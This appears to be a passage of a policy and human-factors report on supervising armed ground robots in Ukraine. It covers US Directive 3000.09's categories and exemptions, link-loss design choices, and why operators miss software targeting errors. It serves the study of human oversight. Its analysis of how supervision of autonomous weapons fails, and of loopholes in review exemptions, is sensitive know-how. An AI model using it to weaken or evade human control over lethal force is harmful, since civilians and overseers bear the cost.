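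*Reverse to Advance* (2026) illustrates the same gap between averages and peaks with robots learning to handle objects such as a test tube and a brush. The researchers tested one robot and calculated that ten would occupy a shared operator 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. They cautioned that these averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and proposed queuing the alerts and pausing each robot that needs help. Pausing suits a robot handling a test tube, but a soldier running towards a trench would keep moving while an armed robot waited for its operator.

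Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of 20 seconds would reduce fan-out from 4 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5. In their simulator, 12 people each supervised four aircraft, with different levels of computer help. When an aircraft had to wait because the operator was busy with another, the delay averaged 35 seconds. When the operator failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention, the delay averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed delays made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

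Including the waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was 36 percent even with automatic firing and a 30-second veto, the setting that demanded the least of the operator. Only three people used each setting, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The experiment is better evidence that operators still have trouble noticing when to intervene when firing is automated.

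Neglect time also depends on the operator's estimate of how long a robot can manage alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated that estimate from how long the robot can really manage. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overpredicted how many robots people could handle, and the gap grew as the operator's estimate moved further from the robot's real ability. If an operator trusts an armed robot alone for 60 seconds but it mislabels a farmer after ten, the operator returns 50 seconds too late.

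In Ukraine, operators can outnumber armed robots. An officer with the call sign Meteor, who has used DevDroid robots near Pokrovsk, told Il Post that each one has two operators, one to drive and one to control the weapon (*L'Ucraina sta mettendo migliaia di questi robot da guerra*, 2026). Operators also remotely controlled the 28 armed robots that attacked near Lyman in November 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* (2026). If each of those robots had two operators, the attack needed 56.

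### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance whether a robot will halt, return, hold fire or continue when commands stop arriving. They need to decide separately for driving and shooting, because a robot may safely do one without an operator but not the other.

*Halting* when the link fails is the simplest rule, and it stops the robot from driving into a village. But it also leaves the robot in the open, where Russian drones could easily find it. Meteor's unit constantly moves its robots to prevent this, a tactic the soldiers call the carousel.

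Returning saves the robot, but it has to find its way without help. DevDroid says its Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, can set its own course using AI, but the extent of its autonomy in combat is still unclear, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*. Noone's *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (2026) reports that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross Ukraine's churned-up no man's land.

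*Holding fire* can be combined with any of the driving rules, but it lets an enemy with a jammer stop the gun from firing just before an assault.

Continuing after the communications link is lost may be acceptable for a robot on a supply run. A robot that continues to fire is then operating within limits set beforehand, even if a person was approving every shot a minute earlier. If the robot fires unless vetoed, its designers also have to decide whether a lost link counts as a veto.

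A less obvious problem is that a short interruption can delay an approval until the situation has changed. Suppose an operator approves a shot at a soldier, the link drops for eight seconds, and the command reaches the robot when a medic is kneeling in the same place. Unless approvals expire after a moment, the robot could shoot the medic even though the operator chose the target carefully.

Aerial drones facing jamming can hit their targets far more often when the machine takes over navigation from the operator. The Decoder, citing a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reports that small attack drones in Ukraine have a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures are for aircraft and do not measure whether the drones chose the right targets.

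Autonomy that keeps a robot working through jamming can also help one person run more robots. Olsen and Goodrich compare a delayed link to an inattentive operator, since in both cases the robot has to manage without instructions for a while. A robot that can cope with a minute of jamming can also cope while its operator is busy elsewhere for a minute, which gives an army short of both reliable links and trained people two reasons to buy the software.

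Better links can reduce the pressure. razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot* reports that the Droid can use Starlink, a mobile phone network or a mesh network, in which radios relay each other's messages. Starlink can switch frequencies quickly, and Russia's military has not had use of it since February 2026, but Noone reports that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it. Designers can also automate only the driving. A robot can then drive itself home under jamming without authority to shoot, but this does not help a commander who needs it to stay and defend a trench.

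### Who fires in Ukraine

Most accounts of armed robots in Ukraine come from the units that use them or the companies that build them, but outsiders have seen a little firsthand. Reuters reporters visited NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that specialises in armed and explosive-carrying robots. Their article in The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, describes operators holding controllers, watching a black-and-white video feed and spraying a tree line with a robot's machine gun.

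This is good evidence that people were firing remotely. It also shows that a robot's gun may be aimed at a place rather than a person. Soldiers often fire along a tree line to keep an enemy from moving, without seeing anyone. Software that draws boxes around people and labels them adds little to the decision to fire this way, which depends on what the operators already know about who is in the trees.

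Footage is weaker evidence. According to 404 Media, The Wall Street Journal watched a video, supplied by Ukraine, of an assault north of Kharkiv in which a ground robot fired its machine gun at the Russian line. A video can show that a gun fired and sometimes what it hit, but not whether an operator aimed by hand or approved a target that software had already aimed at.

#### The robot that held a position for 45 days

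The best-known claim concerns a Droid TW 12.7 operated by NC13. It first appeared in November 2025 in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, which reported an interview by the manufacturer, DevDroid, with the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych. In December the Third Army Corps released a video and said the robot had suppressed every Russian attempt to break through its sector, according to Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*. Later reports quote the commander, the corps or the manufacturer, so they add little independent support.

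The details make the feat more believable but less dramatic. Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot served at several positions, each time at the request of a local command post. Every two days it went back to a crew about four kilometres from the front, who recharged it, serviced the gun and reloaded it. This work took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries. The trip would take more than half an hour each way at the robot's top speed of seven kilometres an hour, so at first it was probably away for about a tenth of the time.

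The robot also carried only 300 rounds, enough for about half a minute of continuous fire from a gun of this type. Yurii Poritskyi, DevDroid's chief executive, said in 24 Канал's *Сам проти російської піхоти* (2026) that the robot's machine gun forced advancing infantry to the ground, and a grenade launcher or aerial drones then attacked them. With so little ammunition, the robot could not have stopped repeated assaults for long without such help.

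Sources give conflicting dates. Business Insider puts the mission in December 2025, which cannot be right because the manufacturer had already described it in November. Poritskyi dates the robot's first use in combat to the summer of 2024, but Zinkevych told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that his team worked on supply and evacuation until the summer of 2025 and only then turned to attacks. Defense Magazine's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Held Key Position Against Russian Assaults for 45 Days* (2026) places the mission in the summer of 2025, which best fits Zinkevych's account.

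According to a corps spokesperson cited by Defense Magazine, the operator was about ten kilometres away. Aerial drones spotted Russian movement and sent the information to the operator, who then fired the machine gun. In that account, people used the drones to find the targets and a person decided to shoot, but it is unclear how much the robot's own software contributed.

#### The assault near Dobropillya

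Noone describes five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya. Operators killed them using two UGVs with heavy machine guns and three aerial drones. The details match an attack that Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment made public in July 2026. Gwara Media (2026) reports that the regiment's video shows two ground robots and small attack drones, without Ukrainian infantry, attacking two houses where five soldiers were hiding.

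According to razomua.media, the robots went first and fired from up to a kilometre away, and aerial drones then finished the attack. *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом* (РБК-Україна, 2026), which draws on the regiment's account, reports that soldiers steered the robot remotely and opened fire. The video supports the claims that robots were present and that the houses were attacked. The number of dead and the statement that all were soldiers come from the regiment.

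A camera outside a house cannot identify the people inside, so the operators must have relied on earlier observation or other intelligence to conclude that the buildings held only soldiers. They probably made this judgement, the most important one about the targets, before the robots arrived. None of these accounts explains how they reached it.

Armed robots had been used in the area before. In August 2025, Ukraine's 93rd Brigade said its robots had driven up to groups of Russian soldiers near Dobropillya and fired machine guns at them from almost point-blank range, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's 93rd Brigade shows how it has mopped up and taken control* (2025). The brigade did not describe how it divided the aiming and firing between people and software.

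#### What units and developers say

Descriptions of the Droid TW 12.7 fit three of the five arrangements. The 33rd Regiment's account, in which soldiers steer and open fire, sounds like teleoperation. razomua.media describes manual targeting combined with automatic aiming, which matches the arrangement in which a human picks the target and the machine tracks it. Meteor told Il Post that the AI detects Russian soldiers moving, frames them, aims and alerts the operator, who decides whether the robot shoots. That account fits the arrangement in which the machine nominates a target and a human approves it.

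All three descriptions may be true, because units can use different versions of the software or switch functions on and off. If so, an outsider can learn very little from the robot's name about what its operator does. According to The Decoder, CSIS found that people still made all attack decisions in Ukraine and that automatic target recognition worked at up to two kilometres. Both findings fit any of the three descriptions.

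Ukrainian officials say they will keep it this way, and told Defense Magazine that a soldier must control every action of these systems, partly because civilians may be present where the systems are used. TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces are also unwilling to automate target selection. This is hard to reconcile with Meteor's description unless "selection" means only the final yes or no, because a robot that finds a person, frames them and points a gun at them has already done much of the selecting.

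The manufacturer's claims need more caution. DevDroid says its algorithms detect and lock on to targets accurately, but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. It also says the Droid was the first ground robot with a confirmed kill of an armoured vehicle, but such a vehicle is larger and easier to recognise than a person. The gun's range is also uncertain, since Meteor gave it as 1.8 kilometres and razomua.media as one. With the camera view used in the earlier example, a person 1.8 kilometres away would be three or four pixels tall. An operator could zoom in, but the gun can reach people who are too far away to identify in a wide view.

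Units' totals can mislead too. NC13 reports more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months and 6,000 lives saved. Zinkevych told Tucha that the 6,000 are soldiers whom robots replaced on attack missions. For example, the unit sent two explosive-carrying robots to destroy a dugout, which might otherwise have needed up to eight people. The figure is an estimate of how many soldiers were kept out of danger, most of whom would presumably have survived the missions.

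The accounts also include surrenders. Il Post reports that in January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot that relayed Ukrainian soldiers' orders through a loudspeaker. Somebody had to recognize the surrender and hold fire. For ordinary engagements, the accounts do not report how long operators looked before firing or how often they rejected a target the software had suggested. Both figures would be much better evidence of the degree of human control than a report that a person pressed the button.

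## What counts as semi-autonomous, and what national rules require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, classifies an armed robot by whether a person or the software selects its targets. The person who presses the fire button may not have selected the target. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, software may largely determine which people the operator considers as targets.

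### Three definitions

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, after someone activates it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition used "human operator", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 edition defines an operator as a person.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* also counts as autonomous, not semi-autonomous. It is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A robot that fires unless a human on the loop vetoes the shot is one example.

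A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected targets by priority and choose when to fire.

It is easy to overlook that a semi-autonomous robot could choose when to fire. Suppose an operator selects a soldier as the target, and the soldier then ducks behind a wall. The robot could wait and fire by itself when the soldier reappears twenty seconds later. If the soldier comes out with both hands raised, the operator has to notice and cancel the shot. A rule that a person must approve each shot at the moment of firing would prohibit the robot from firing by itself in this way.

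### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". A commander can exercise that judgement long before the shot, by setting the area, period and type of target for a robot that will then fire by itself. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

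The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This makes some sense, since a ship's crew under attack by a dozen missiles may not have time to approve each interception, whereas a robot at the edge of a village can often wait. But a flexible standard is also hard to breach. The word "appropriate" does not settle whether a second and a half is enough time for an operator to judge each figure, so that decision is left to the officials who review the weapon, if there is a review.

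### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering in the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

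Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, provided they have no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at *materiel*, meaning equipment. A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. The last one covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. For a ground robot, the rules work out roughly like this:

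| What the robot does | Category | Senior approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones that attack it, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Shoots soldiers who attack it, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Jams any hostile drone it detects | Autonomous | No |
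| Fires at any "armed person" in a field for two hours | Autonomous | Yes |
| Usually waits for an operator to select, but has an automatic mode for use against people | Both | Yes |

The self-defence exemption matters most for ground robots, and it may be wider than it looks. It covers firing at equipment but not at people, so a robot could shoot down a rocket without senior approval but not shoot the soldier who launched it. However, a tank or a pick-up truck is also equipment, even with people inside, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. The wording would probably let the Pentagon field a robot without senior approval that fires by itself at military vehicles threatening it, as long as an operator can intervene. The risk that the software would mistake a farmer's pick-up for a military vehicle would then be left to ordinary testing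 and legal review.

Before development, the senior officials check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, or stop or ask the operator for further input. Plans are enough at this stage, but before fielding the officials need evidence. They look for trained operators, controls that those operators readily understand, a completed legal review and realistic tests that include an enemy's countermeasures. They also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or data, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

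A weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures takes it outside its earlier approval. Moving an autonomous robot from an empty trench line to an inhabited village could require a new review, because far more of its alerts would be false there.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still follow the directive's other rules on testing, training, controls and legal review. The exemption removes a second check, by officials outside the programme, on whether the operator can really judge the targets.

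The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The separate testing rules still apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Human Rights Watch (2023) had urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and conduct its reviews openly. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

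The public knows little about how the review works in practice, and the Pentagon declines to discuss the process for particular weapons. By March 2019, more than six years after the first edition, no weapon had needed a review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). This may be because the military was building hardly any autonomous weapons in those years, or because its programmes fitted the exemptions. The 2023 edition added a flow chart and a working group to advise on the process, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

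### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and as of early December 2026 the 2023 edition is the latest confirmed text. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so some legislators may know about changes that have not been made public.

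The memorandum hints at the direction of the revision but contains no new definitions. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A robot with a human on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving its shots.

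A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). Horowitz was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that the memorandum showed "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the 90-day deadline was tight. These views are compatible, because the Pentagon could keep every principle in the directive and still leave its testers too little time to apply them.

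Congress could put some of the rules into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from rewriting them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. Meanwhile, Hegseth proposed in October an Autonomous Warfare Command to fight with autonomous weapons, and two months later an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

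### What it means to select a target

The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may also do the job of "identifying potential targets", so only the words "for engagement" distinguish the two tasks. For example, software may identify a figure as an armed soldier, and the operator then chooses that figure as someone to shoot. The definition does not depend on how much the operator knew when making that choice.

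The categories also rest on different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A robot that could fire by itself but whose army never intends it to fits both definitions, and that intention determines whether it needs senior review.

Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril. They can apparently carry out a whole attack alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. If so, procedure and settings keep the drone semi-autonomous, as they may for the SGR-A1 sentry gun in Korea. Under the directive, American commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that would require senior review. This is a real safeguard, but outsiders can seldom check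 whether commanders comply. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya, though its manufacturer disputes that account.

#### A gunner designates a vehicle

A gunner watching a road through a robot's camera sees an armoured vehicle, judges it hostile and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the vehicle, aims the gun and perhaps times the burst. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the gunner selected the target before the software acted on it. It needs no senior review unless it also has an autonomous mode.

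Even here, a tracking error could make the robot hit a passing civilian lorry that nobody selected. Under the directive, such a shot is an *unintended engagement*. It does not make the weapon autonomous, because nobody intended the weapon to choose the lorry.

#### An operator accepts one of three highlighted figures

Suppose the camera at the tree line has 40 people and objects in view. The software highlights three of them as "armed person" and puts the farmer with the hoe at the top of the list. The operator accepts that selection.

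Under the directive, the robot is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because the software cued three potential targets and the operator selected one. But the software had already ruled out 37 other candidates, which the operator may never have looked at, while the operator ruled out only two. The operator relied on the software's label in believing that the farmer was armed, and contributed only the decision to shoot the farmer rather than one of the other two, or nobody.

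The operator's decision can still matter a great deal. An operator may know that friendly troops are in the trees, or may refuse to select any of the three figures and keep watching until one starts digging with the hoe. This requires enough time, a good enough view and some reason to doubt the label. The directive addresses these conditions in its rules on controls and training, but not in its definition of selection. Under that definition, an operator who has watched the figures through a drone's camera for ten minutes "selects" the target, and so does one who has had only a second and a half.

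The difficulty is sharper when the software highlights a single figure and the gun already points at it. If the robot waits for the operator to press a button, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If it fires after a second and a half unless the operator cancels, it is autonomous, and its use against people requires that review. When the operator is attentive but has no time to judge, the two robots may shoot almost the same people, although only the first holds fire if the operator looks away or the link fails. The legal distinction therefore reflects a real difference in safety, but it does not reliably show whether a person has judged a shot.

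It may also be unclear whether the farmer's death counts as an unintended engagement, which the directive defines as force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target. The operator meant to shoot that figure, but only because they believed it was a soldier. An investigator who considered only the button press could record the shot as intended. The better reading is that the system failed, since the directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

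Soldiers have always chosen targets from what others show them, which is a strong argument that filtered information doesn't make human selection a sham. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt. No software had picked the possible targets, and Ramos made the wrong choice despite unusually good support.

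Ramos thinks that AI might have flagged contradictions that day, but argues that people should keep the decision. The case shows that human selection doesn't guarantee accuracy. It also suggests that when software replaces the snipers, an operator loses the chance to question the observer. A platoon leader can ask a sniper what moved and how clearly the sniper saw it, but an operator looking at a highlighted box gets only the explanation that the software's designers built in.

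The software that proposes targets may not be on the robot. An unarmed drone might find the figures, and a program at a command post might rank them and send three to the operator. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover the machines that did most to narrow down the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the software *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the ranking program under the directive. Officials would then have to decide where the chain begins, since maps and ordinary intelligence databases also affect what an operator sees.

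#### An operator approves a group and the robot chooses within it

An operator may select a *specific target group* instead of one target. This must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or a type, such as one model of tank. The directive's other examples are a flight of aircraft and a flotilla of ships, and none of the three involves people on foot.

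Suppose an operator watches four soldiers enter a ruined barn and approves all four as targets. The robot then decides which to fire at first, and when. It is still semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, because the operator selected the targets. If the operator had instead approved "armed people in the field east of the road", the robot would be selecting individual targets from a class, which would make it autonomous and subject to senior review.

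But the group may not stay together. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which drones are launched against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

People on foot scatter faster and are harder to tell apart. The four soldiers might leave the barn by the back while a wall blocks the camera for ten seconds. The robot then sees five figures among the trees, the soldiers and the farmer. If another camera has followed each soldier without a break, the robot can keep to the approved group. If it instead looks for anyone labelled "armed person", the farmer is as eligible a target as the soldiers. Selection has then passed from the operator to the software, even though nobody has changed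 a setting or given a new order.

Whether such a robot needs senior review depends on its developers' intent. If they meant it to find lost targets this way, it has an autonomous mode and should go to review. The directive does not specify how long approval of a group lasts or how closely its members must stay together, but it requires a weapon to stop or ask for further input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the operator intended. If the robot asked again after losing sight of a group member, a person would still select the targets, but some soldiers would escape.

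### Rules in Britain, China and Ukraine

Britain has no equivalent of the American categories. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so British policy does not require approval of every shot either. In 2023 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

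Without a definition, British officials do not have to decide whether accepting a figure the robot has highlighted counts as selecting it. They also have no clear threshold at which a weapon's autonomy requires senior review. A later Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936 (2024), covers defence AI in general and sets the level of scrutiny according to risk. A British robot that highlights three figures could therefore get closer scrutiny than an American one if officials rated it risky enough.

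China has published no comparable rules for its own forces, so the nearest guide is what it has told UN negotiators. In a 2018 paper, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, involve no human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A robot that its commander can switch off lacks at least one of these features, even if it selects every target itself. A second paper, in 2022, treated highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if people keep control and can suspend them at any time. This standard is much closer to the American idea of operator supervision than to approval of each target.

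Ukraine's stated position, taken literally, is the strictest. Ukrainian officials have said that a soldier must control every action of these systems, which would rule out a robot that chooses targets from an approved group or decides when to fire. But they said this to the press, without providing the definitions and review procedure that would make it testable.

### When a supplier sets the limit

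AI companies can also restrict how armed forces use their products. In 2026 this led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

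Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's policy. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review or get a waiver, so "any lawful use" could include them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not object to partly autonomous ones. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer, and it has the most influence before the contract is signed.

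The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government says this is meant to protect troops and preserve the constitutional chain of command. If a supplier could withdraw targeting software during a battle, soldiers might lose their cover because of a decision by company staff who are not accountable to voters. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

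The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that switches off a system already in use. It is weaker against a restriction that both sides agree to before the sale, because the army then knows what it is buying and can choose another supplier. The control over modifications prevents a company from sending an untested update to a robot in the field, but it could also delay a fix for software that keeps mistaking tools for rifles.

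The dispute concerned general-purpose AI models, but most of the recognition software tested for ground robots is much smaller and more specialised. If suppliers of that software adopted the same limit, they would also have to define what counts as selecting a target. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" that followed the American definition would still permit a robot that highlights three figures and waits for an operator to accept one.

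## Why supervisors miss the machine's mistakes

Three separate problems might lead an operator to approve a shot at a farmer whom the software has wrongly labelled "armed person". Automation bias leads the operator to accept the label without really checking it. Loss of vigilance sets in when the operator has watched for hours and little has happened. Loss of situational awareness leaves even an alert and sceptical operator without the information that would have raised a doubt. A rest break helps a tired operator, but not one whose camera doesn't show the farmhouse.

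### Bias, boredom and a narrow view

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a shot at the farmer because of the label on the box. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert appeared, for example by never looking at the hedge where two children are hiding.

Better software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct boxes has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so has little reason to spend five seconds checking it.

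Vigilance fades even when the machine gives no advice to follow. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the problem in the 1940s because radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed markedly more jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor guarding an empty field through a robot's camera has a similar job.

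People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people overlooked about 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. As the software improves, wrong labels become rarer, and the supervisor becomes more likely to miss each one that remains.

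Situational awareness means knowing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A soldier lying at the edge of a field might have seen a farmer leave the house and heard a dog greet them. The robot's operator sees only a ten-degree view, with boxes drawn around what the software has detected. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* notes that, in earlier research, highlighting helped people to detect targets. Highlighting also draws their attention away from whatever the software has not highlighted. Operators find this hard to notice because the screen looks complete even when the software has missed an important person.

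### Ability to tell targets apart, and readiness to say yes

An operator may make errors because they cannot tell a farmer from a soldier or because they are too willing to approve the machine's targets. Counting the errors does not show which is the cause, but signal detection theory measures the two separately.

Suppose each figure on the screen gives the operator an impression of how much it looks like an armed soldier. Soldiers give a stronger impression than farmers on average, but the two groups overlap, and a farmer with a hoe may look more soldierly than a soldier whose rifle is out of sight. The operator approves a shot when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and measures how well the operator can tell them apart. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the cut-off, and measures how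 ready the operator is to say yes. Researchers calculate both from two shares:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real targets that the operator approves, and F is the share of non-targets that the operator approves. The function z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A negative c means the operator leans towards approving.

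In the earlier example with the middle threshold, the software raised about 48 alerts, 19 for lawful targets and 29 false. An operator with a clear picture approves 90 percent of the lawful targets and 20 percent of the false alerts. That gives a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and a c of −0.22.

After a week of correct boxes, the same operator starts to trust the software when in doubt, and approves 98 percent of the real targets and half of the false alerts. The operator's eyesight and the picture have not changed, so d′ is still 2.12, but c has fallen to −1.06. As a result, the operator approves fire on one or two more soldiers and about nine more people who are not lawful targets.

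A recommendation should move the operator's criterion somewhat, because an alert is evidence. In the earlier example, only 2 percent of all objects were lawful targets, but about 39 percent of flagged objects were. In the village, only about 6 percent of alerts were right, so the operator should demand much stronger evidence from the picture before approving. The operator is biased when the criterion moves further than the alert justifies.

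### When the operator and the software make the same mistakes

An operator who rejects 80 percent of the 29 false nominations lets about six through. If the operator sees only the same dim, blurred image that the software misclassified, and rejects just 30 percent, about 20 get through. The table also shows the effect on real targets, assuming that the blurred image reduces the operator's d′ to 0.5.

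| Operator | Real targets approved, of 19 | False nominations approved, of 29 | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, careful | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| Clear picture, inclined to agree | 19 | 15 | 56% |
| Same poor picture as the software | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Approves everything | 19 | 29 | 39% |

With the poor picture, the human check raises the share of approvals that are correct by only five percentage points over approving everything, and it rejects three real targets.

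A human check helps to the extent that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose the software wrongly flags 29 of 980 non-targets, or about 3 percent. If the operator would wrongly approve 20 percent of non-targets regardless of which ones they saw, they would approve about six of the 29, or 0.6 percent of all the non-targets. But the software flagged those 29 because they looked most like armed soldiers, and many will look like armed soldiers to a person too. An army that tested its operators on ordinary pictures of villagers would therefore overestimate how many of the software's mistakes they would catch.

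A supervisor's check is independent when it uses information the software did not. If the software has mistaken a hoe for a rifle, a drone overhead might show the hoe's blade. An operator who has watched the field for three evenings may know that somebody clears the ditch at dusk. A nearby patrol could report that a family still lives in the house. A sharper version of the same picture also helps, but less if the hoe's resemblance to a rifle caused the mistake.

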